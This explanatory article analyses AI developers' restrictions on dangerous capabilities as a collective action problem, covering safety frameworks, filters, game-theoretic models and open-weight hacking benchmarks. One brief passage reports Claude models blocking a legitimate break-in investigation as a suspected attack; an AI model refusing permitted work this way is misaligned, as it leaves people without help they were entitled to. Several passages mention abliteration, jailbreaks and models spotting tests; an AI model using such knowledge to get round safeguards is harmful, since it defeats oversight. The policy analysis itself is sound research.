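# Unilateral safeguards as a collective action problem among AI developers

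## What does a developer do when it concedes a dangerous capability?

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models commonly test each new one before selling it, to see whether it could help someone do harm on a very large scale, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. If the tests show that it could, or can't rule it out, the company normally limits what users can get out of the model. Some competitors, however, sell similar capability with fewer limits, and some publish their models for anyone to download. When one developer limits a model and at least one rival with similar capability does not, the limit is a unilateral restriction. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much good these restrictions do and who bears the burden.

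### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A developer's promise to test and react is in its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a document. According to the paper, a framework should follow an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the company must have a matching safeguard in place, and if it cannot build the safeguard, it should pause.

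The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with no more than, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, is met if a model could replace an expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Another covers AI research itself. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. OpenAI rates its models in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement, and the two ratings that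 matter here are High and, above it, Critical.

Most of this is voluntary, and much of it is vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, partly because so many of the promises depend on what the company considers "appropriate" at the time. Even so, regulation has begun to rely on these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. A company that passes a threshold it named is therefore in a more difficult position than one that never named any.

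### What a concession gives up

While a model is too weak to do something dangerous, such as help with a bioweapon, its developer can argue that there is little to guard. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. A concession is a developer's statement that its model has reached a capability threshold, or that it can no longer rule this out. After conceding, the developer can no longer rely on the inability argument and has to show that its safeguards would hold against people who are trying to get round them. That claim covers every future user of the product and is much harder to support than a claim of inability, which can rest on poor test scores.

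OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity but could still argue that they fell short of the Critical level. In its tests, two of the models found vulnerabilities and parts of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) but failed to carry out a whole attack on a hardened system by themselves. OpenAI could no longer make this argument for GPT-6 Astra, the next generation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* of that model, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

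Developers often concede only that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. It also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

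Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, run many of the tests and judge the results, with some help from outside testers. A concession is therefore evidence of how thoroughly the developer tested as well as of what the model can do. A developer that tests less, or sets a higher threshold, is less likely to concede that its model has a dangerous capability.

### The kinds of restriction

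A restriction is a safeguard that limits what users can get from a model. The main kind is the filter. Anthropic's 2024 plans for its filters use separate machine-learning models, called classifiers, to check what the user types and what the model writes during the conversation. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a fragment of text), so it can detect an answer that becomes dangerous partway through. Slower classifiers review conversations afterwards, and staff patch any jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) that is discovered.

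Developers also train the model itself to refuse. Users see a refusal whether the model or a filter blocks the request, but one layer can fail while the other works. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. The outside testers received several versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched off. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a test on evading screening. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused them throughout, so the classifiers must have produced nearly all of the refusals. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

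A gentler option is routing, in which the developer's system passes a suspicious request to an older or weaker model, so the customer still gets an answer, though a worse one. With vetted access, the developer blocks a capability for the public but opens it to people it has checked. Anthropic designed its scheme to judge applicants by how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their intended use is. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for security work, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists one called Fairwind. Such schemes matter most in cybersecurity, because defenders need much the same skill to patch a flaw as attackers need to exploit it.

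The bluntest instrument is to delay a release or withhold the model altogether. Even that leaves the developer's own staff using it.

Filters, routing and vetting all depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters, or weights, which anyone can then run and alter and which the developer cannot recall. Prompts go to machines the developer cannot monitor, and downloaders don't have to install its classifiers, which are separate programs. Trained refusals do come with the weights, but users can remove them by a process called abliteration, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack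 oversight* that safeguards on these models are "effectively meaningless". A patient developer could perhaps make the safeguards somewhat harder to remove, but the only restriction it can count on is its decision, before publication, about whether to release a model and how capable a model to release.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that people who protect computer systems need models as good as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

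### The main concessions, May 2025 to September 2026

- May 2025, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released this model under its ASL-3 protections ("AI Safety Level 3") before it had settled whether the model had passed the threshold for help with weapons. As Anthropic now describes the package, it includes classifiers, exemptions from them for trusted users, a continual hunt for jailbreaks and tighter security around the weights.
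- July 2025, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gave a High rating in biology and chemistry to this system, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. This too was a precaution, and it brought closer monitoring of conversations about biology along with trained refusals.
- February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company routed requests that looked risky to an older model and let security professionals apply for fuller access.
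- April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not put this model on general sale. It went to a small number of trusted organizations, as Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* recounts.
- June 2026, Claude Fable 5. Here Anthropic went back to a public release, with guardrails on the model instead of a short list of customers. Washington briefly forced the company to suspend access to it that same month. The guardrails could misfire, too: when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work as a suspected attack, and the investigators turned to open-weight models.
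- September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's first Critical rating in cybersecurity came with the release of this model and of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, while OpenAI blocked the writing of exploits and promised more complex work to trusted Daybreak users later.

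Over these sixteen months, the focus of the concessions shifted from biology to hacking, which probably matters more than the change in the labels. Few customers want help with pathogens, but many write software, and some of them have legitimate reasons to ask how to break it.

### Since October 2026

Google has joined the two companies. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, planning to release it more widely once it had their feedback. Its safety report came out in October. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds", so this is the weaker sort of concession.

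OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also its first public release rated High for AI self-improvement. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, none of the models broke into a fully protected target.

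OpenAI tightened the default limits in response, and admitted that this hinders some legitimate research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Only a smaller group that OpenAI approves separately gets looser settings, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, by contrast, describes the release as putting on open sale abilities comparable to those OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. That is a fair description of the models' capabilities, but it is misleading about what customers can get the models to do. The size of that gap depends on the filters, and OpenAI reported that the new models had at first resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra.

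Some models have not been released. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between the models' power and human control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the options under discussion include keeping future models inside the laboratories permanently and stopping the training of stronger ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted either option as a general policy.

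The big open-weight developers look very different. Moonshot and DeepSeek, both Chinese, appear not to have announced that any of their models has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. Moonshot advertises "frontier-level performance" in some categories for Kimi K3, while granting that the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek did publish a risk policy in December 2026, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes its three levels. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model already out. A model that matches or beats that one needs strict mitigations, explicit approval and, if its weights are to be released, a test with its guardrails off. At the global frontier, DeepSeek must withhold the weights unless it can show an adequate margin of safety. This is a real commitment on paper, but it sorts models by their strength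 relative to other companies' models, so DeepSeek can assign a model to any level without conceding that it has dangerous weapons or hacking capabilities.

Among the Western companies with a framework, Microsoft and Cohere also seem to have made no comparable concession. So three developers have said publicly that their models are, or may be, dangerous enough to restrict, and they compete with companies that have not said this.

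## Why is restricting a model a collective action problem?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restrict their models in a market where some rivals don't. When one of them blocks a request, the user may be able to take it to another company's model. The developer then loses some business, and its restriction protects the public less than it would if every company blocked the same request.

### The developer's choice

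A developer has reason to restrict a model when

*private gains + (weight × harm averted) > cost of safeguards + margin lost with departing customers.*

Private gains are the benefits a developer would get from restricting even if it didn't care about the public, such as fewer lawsuits and fines or a better reputation with cautious buyers. Harm averted is the reduction in expected harm to everybody from this one restriction, given what rivals are doing. The weight is the share of that harm the developer treats as its own loss, ranging from 0 if it ignores the harm to 1 if it counts a dollar of damage to strangers the same as a dollar of lost profit. The other side of the comparison consists of the cost of building and running the safeguards and the profit the developer would have made on customers who leave.

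Nobody can measure these quantities well, especially the harm, but the condition still shows which of them depend on rivals. Filters cost about the same to run whatever competitors do, while the harm averted and the margin lost both depend on whether an unrestricted model is available elsewhere.

The weight a developer gives to harm to others is normally well below 1. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while they were at OpenAI, explains why. Customers, courts and regulators usually push companies towards safe products, but they push less hard when the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Economists call such harm a negative externality. Misuse is an extreme case, because the victims of a pathogen or a hospital hack are nearly all strangers to the developer. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so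 it has little financial reason to distinguish a harm that would bankrupt it from one ten times as large.

Providers can have a market incentive to prevent ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to competing firms, which bear the cost of these accidents. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider recovers some of its safety spending through the access fee, though it may still spend too little because it doesn't capture the whole benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a filter that blocks dangerous answers if they want one of those answers, or a legitimate answer that the filter blocks by mistake.

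### Two developers whose customers can switch

In an invented example, two developers sell equally capable models. Safeguards cost 1.2 (the unit could be $100 million; only the comparisons matter). A developer that restricts alone loses 2 in profit to its rival. Expected harm is 10 unless both restrict, because an attacker needs only one unrestricted model. Each developer weights harm at 0.2, so it counts a harm of 10 as a loss of 2. Restricting brings no private gains.

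| Outcome | Payoff if customers switch | Payoff if customers stay |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | −1.2 each | −1.2 each |
| Neither restricts | −2 each | −2 each |
| One restricts: the restrictor | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| One restricts: its rival | 0 | −2 |

In the column where customers switch, a developer whose rival restricts gets −1.2 by restricting too and 0 by not restricting, since the 2 it gains in customers cancels the 2 it bears in harm. If the rival doesn't restrict, a developer that does spends 1.2 on safeguards, loses 2 in customers and still bears 2 in harm, for a total of −5.2, compared with −2 if it doesn't restrict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by not restricting whatever the other does, yet both end up with −2 when they could have had −1.2. The public does worst, suffering a harm of 10 that safeguards costing a total of 2.4 would have prevented.

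Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem roughly as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, meaning that each party thinks the other is likely to cooperate. The other four are payoffs: a good result if both cooperate, a small loss for a party that cooperates alone, a small gain for a party that exploits the other's cooperation, and a bad result if neither cooperates.

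In the example, a developer that is certain its rival will restrict still prefers the 0 it gets from not restricting to the −1.2 it gets from restricting, so promises and goodwill won't change the outcome unless the payoffs change. A fine of more than 1.2 for not restricting would make it worth restricting when the rival does, and a fine of more than 3.2 would make it worth restricting even when the rival doesn't. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

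Developers make the argument themselves. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified rewriting its safety framework in February 2026 mainly by citing a collective action problem.

### When customers stay

Now suppose that no customers switch, perhaps because few use the blocked capability or because changing suppliers is too much trouble. A developer that restricts alone gets −3.2, and its rival gets −2. Each developer now prefers to restrict if its rival does (−1.2 rather than −2) and not to restrict if its rival doesn't (−2 rather than −3.2), so the outcome is stable if both restrict or if neither does. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

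Whether restricting is worthwhile depends on how much a developer trusts its rival to do the same. Restricting costs 1.2 for certain and saves the developer 2 in felt harm only if the rival restricts too, so it is worth doing when the developer thinks the chance of that is above 60%. If customers worth 0.5 would leave a lone restrictor for its rival, the threshold rises to 85%. At 0.8 it reaches 100%, and beyond that the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Cooperation can therefore break down without most customers leaving, because the lost margin only has to exceed the gap between the harm the developer feels and the cost of its safeguards.

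Researchers have not agreed on which game best describes AI developers' situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in strategic dilemmas, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Restricting a model already on sale resembles both, because it is a safe practice that may reduce the developer's market share.

The example also assumes weakest-link risk, meaning that the least safeguarded model determines the total risk, so safeguards on the others don't lower it. The idea comes from the economics of public goods. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount sometimes depends on the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link in a chain, and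 sometimes on the largest, as when any one success is enough for everyone.

Free riding is a milder problem under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together. Others can't make up for a person who neglects his link, so each person has a strong reason to do his part if he expects the rest to do theirs. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. In experiments for *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most when only the largest contribution counted, as the theory predicted.

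This is less encouraging for AI developers than for Hirshleifer's contributors, who don't compete and so can't win each other's customers by neglecting their share of the work. AI developers do compete for customers, and that competition turns the assurance game in the example into a prisoner's dilemma.

### A developer that never restricts

If a third developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model and never restricts it, the harm under weakest-link risk is 10 whatever the other two do. If both of them restrict, each loses 1.2 from safeguards and 2 from the harm, for a payoff of −3.2, compared with −2 if neither restricts. The two no longer face a dilemma, because their restrictions avert no harm and they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

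Hirshleifer's theory leads to the same conclusion. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link rule as X = min *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is what person *i* contributes and X is what everyone gets. Each person has a level beyond which he won't contribute, however much the others give, and the equilibrium is at the lowest of these levels. If the most reluctant member's level is zero, no one else contributes either.

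Game theorists call a game deadlock when both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has such payoffs in each round, where two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, each player gets 59 if both play safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin if both play unsafe. Safe play is therefore better for both once the risk of ruin passes about 13%. But the risk in that experiment is private, so players who take more care make themselves safer. Under weakest-link risk, two developers facing an equally capable open-weight model can't make themselves or anyone else safer by restricting their own models, however large the harm.

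The argument that unilateral restriction is futile depends on the strict assumption that everyone who would misuse a restricted model can get the same help from the open-weight one. Suppose instead that each unrestricted model adds a harm of 5, perhaps because some attackers use whatever product they already have and give up when it refuses. Three unrestricted models then cause a total harm of 15, and each restriction prevents 5 of it whatever other developers do.

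A developer with a weight of 0.2 values the benefit of restricting its model at 1.0, less than the 1.2 it would spend, so it doesn't restrict. With a weight of 0.3, it values the benefit at 1.5 and restricts even if no other developer does. This assumes that customers stay with a developer that restricts alone. If it also lost customers worth 2, its weight would have to exceed 0.64 for it to restrict.

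At a weight of 0.2, the two developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though no customers switch. Each restriction is worth 1.0 to the developer that adopts it and another 1.0 to its rival. The combined benefit of 2.0 exceeds the restriction's cost of 1.2, but the adopter's own benefit does not, so neither developer restricts. Each is left with −3, when both would have had −2.2 if they had both restricted. When harms add up, a restriction does some good whatever others do, but each developer is tempted to leave restricting to the other.

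The game therefore depends on two facts, whether customers switch and how risks combine. At a weight of 0.2 the cases are:

| Case | Customers switch | Customers stay |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers, weakest-link risk | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| With an open-weight releaser, weakest-link risk | No reason to restrict | No reason to restrict |
| With an open-weight releaser, harms add up | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |

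Raising the weight to 0.3 changes only the bottom right-hand case, where both developers now restrict without waiting for each other.

Real misuse probably lies somewhere between the weakest-link rule and the simple sum. Hirshleifer also allowed for such cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a multiplier. Setting every multiplier to 1 gives the simple sum, while setting the smallest contribution's multiplier to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the weakest-link rule. If the multipliers fall gradually, the least careful developer matters most, but the others still matter. How quickly they fall for AI misuse depends on how many of the people one model turns away then use another.

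### Models of AI races

Most formal models of competition between AI developers are about speed. The developers in them choose how fast to build, or how much care to take while building, but seldom what to let customers do with the finished product, so the results only partly apply to restrictions on use.

The standard starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

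Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in a team's safety level, *s*, raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* among *n* similar teams. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the chance with two teams rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival keeps only as much safety as its lead allows.

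This model describes corner-cutting well but restriction poorly. It assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas a person looking for help with an attack may get it from the fourth-best AI. It also assumes that the race happens once and has a single prize. According to an article in Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line, and AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead, and expect the pressure on safety to persist as long as being first brings some advantage.

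Later models of the race add economic detail. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence. When there are more firms, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Past a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three teach, highlights a more hopeful result, that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

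In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs and finds that when one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. A rule binding all three achieves far more. In Gan's main scenario, it would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, compared with racing.

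Gan separates two reasons for racing. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab bears only its share of the danger it adds. These reasons correspond roughly to customers who switch and to harm that the developer doesn't bear. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when Gan averages over both orders of removal, and 44% in a milder scenario that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

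If this held for restrictions, protecting careful developers from losing customers would do more good than persuading them to care more about the public. That seems plausible, but Gan's figures are weak support for it. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest looks powerful largely because the other motives in the model would not produce a race that fast on their own. The labs' payoffs also depend only on surviving and on who arrives first, not on customers.

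In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. The danger in the model is an AI that escapes its developer's control. Publishing an AI system's weights also gives its capabilities to people who want to misuse them. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so its result on openness needs particular care when applied to the release of weights.

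### Repeated play, many players and permanent releases

The two developers in the example choose only once, but real developers release models every few months and can respond to each other. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is generally easier under such conditions. Suppose each developer restricts for as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other stops. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1.2 immediately and loses 0.8 in every later round. It does better to keep restricting if it values the next round at 60% or more of the present one, which is not a demanding condition for a company that expects to be around in a year.

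However, the figure rises to about 77% if a developer can loosen its filters and its rival notices only after two rounds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about delayed detection from a much richer model, in which two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that stops cooperating builds a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

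This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose once and can't retaliate, so a leader can use information only to judge how close the next team is. Fudenberg and Koh are probably the better guide for developers that compete release after release.

Their main result is that the level of risk can change the game. A disaster in their model ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low, the pacing strategy they study is not an equilibrium and the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, as in an assurance game. At high risk, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. So two firms that care only about profit might slow down without a regulator if the risk to them is high enough. Misuse may not pose that much risk to them. An attack carried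 out with a chatbot's help could kill many people and still leave every AI company in business, including the one that supplied the chatbot.

Assuming only two players is also a simplification. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses two identical players to match the contest between the United States and China, but notes that companies and smaller states may be in the race too. The number of players is especially important under weakest-link risk, because one refusal is enough to spoil everyone else's effort. In the assurance game above, a developer needed to be 60% sure that its one rival would restrict its model too. With the twelve companies that have safety frameworks, it would need to be about 95% sure of each of the other eleven, if they decide independently.

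The players also differ. A company that sells access through its own servers can restrict one capability and keep selling the rest. An open-weight developer has to withhold or weaken the whole model, so it gives up much more of its product for the same protection. Assigning both the same safeguard cost of 1.2 ignores this difference.

The permanence of a weight release is the feature that fits the collective action framing worst. Cooperation in repeated games relies on players being able to change course. Players threaten to retaliate, and Askell and colleagues add that some forgiveness helps because it can stop one mistake from setting off a spiral of distrust. But a developer that has published weights can't reverse the release in response to either retaliation or forgiveness, and according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nothing guarantees that others will adopt a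 corrected version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that a model that can't be released safely must not be released at all.

An open-weight release lowers the value to other developers of restricting the same capability in every later round. If the weakest-link rule holds, that value falls to zero, and a single release ends an assurance game that two developers had sustained for years. The releaser may regret it and hold back its next model, but that restricts only what the next model can do. Each open-weight release in effect sets a floor under the capability that anyone can use without restrictions. Restrictions above that floor can still avert harm until someone releases a model capable enough to raise it.

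## How close are the unrestricted alternatives?

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. In some hacking tests it came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept off general sale in April. This is the best evidence so far that an unrestricted model can catch up with a restricted one within months, though it shows little about biology.

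How close a rival model is depends on what one measures. Ordinary customers care most about general capability, which is how well a model does across a broad mix of tasks. Capability thresholds concern dangerous capability in one domain, such as hacking, and safeguards determine how much of that capability a user can get. If a restricted model blocks a user's request, a rival is a good substitute as long as it is capable enough in that domain and will answer, almost regardless of its general capability.

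The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, NIST, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Overall, the model performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In hacking, it was only about four months behind, performing like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its safeguards were mixed.

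### General capability

Researchers usually express how far open-weight models trail closed ones as a lag. They take an open-weight model's score, find a leading closed model that scored about as well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the general lag had been about four months. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had used outside data to put the lag at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing.

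A four-month lag can be a small gap in capability when closed models are improving slowly or a large one just after a jump, so the lag alone doesn't show how much better the leader is. CAISI also plots models on a capability scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). A model 400 points above one that solves a task half the time should solve it about 91% of the time.

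GLM-5.3 does particularly well at coding. In August it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside benchmark of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA. Z.ai describes it as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities". If that is right, an open-weight developer can produce a model with dangerous hacking abilities without aiming to, by competing for programmers as users.

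Only a year earlier, in 2025, CAISI compared three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's lagged furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of those tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

### Hacking ability before GLM-5.3

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

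One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that normally take ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

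On these tasks, then, an open-weight model caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex about four months after OpenAI conceded that model's High rating in cybersecurity.

The other kind of test simulated an attack on a whole network. One of these simulations has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI ran it ten times per model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this simulation was therefore longer than the headline range.

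More recent closed models are much further ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the simulation, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

AISI gives the simulations less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so finishing one doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company. On the other hand, AISI didn't specially tune the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

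The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run of the simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it the best open-weight model so far, though still far behind the leading American models. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI calls the comparison preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from this benchmark alone.

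This evidence left open whether open-weight models could match the advance closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. AISI warned that its lag figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that advance.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks. During that time, vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. This is closer to a concession than anything Moonshot or DeepSeek appears to have made. But Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)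 reports, so any restriction on the model itself lasted about two weeks.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of CAISI's cyber benchmarks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

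On 29 September, Anthropic's researchers published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It found that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance.

Anthropic also has a harder internal benchmark, in which a model must take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher. These numbers are too small to rank the two models. But GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had no successes, nor did Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. So GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos Preview and ahead of the other open-weight models.

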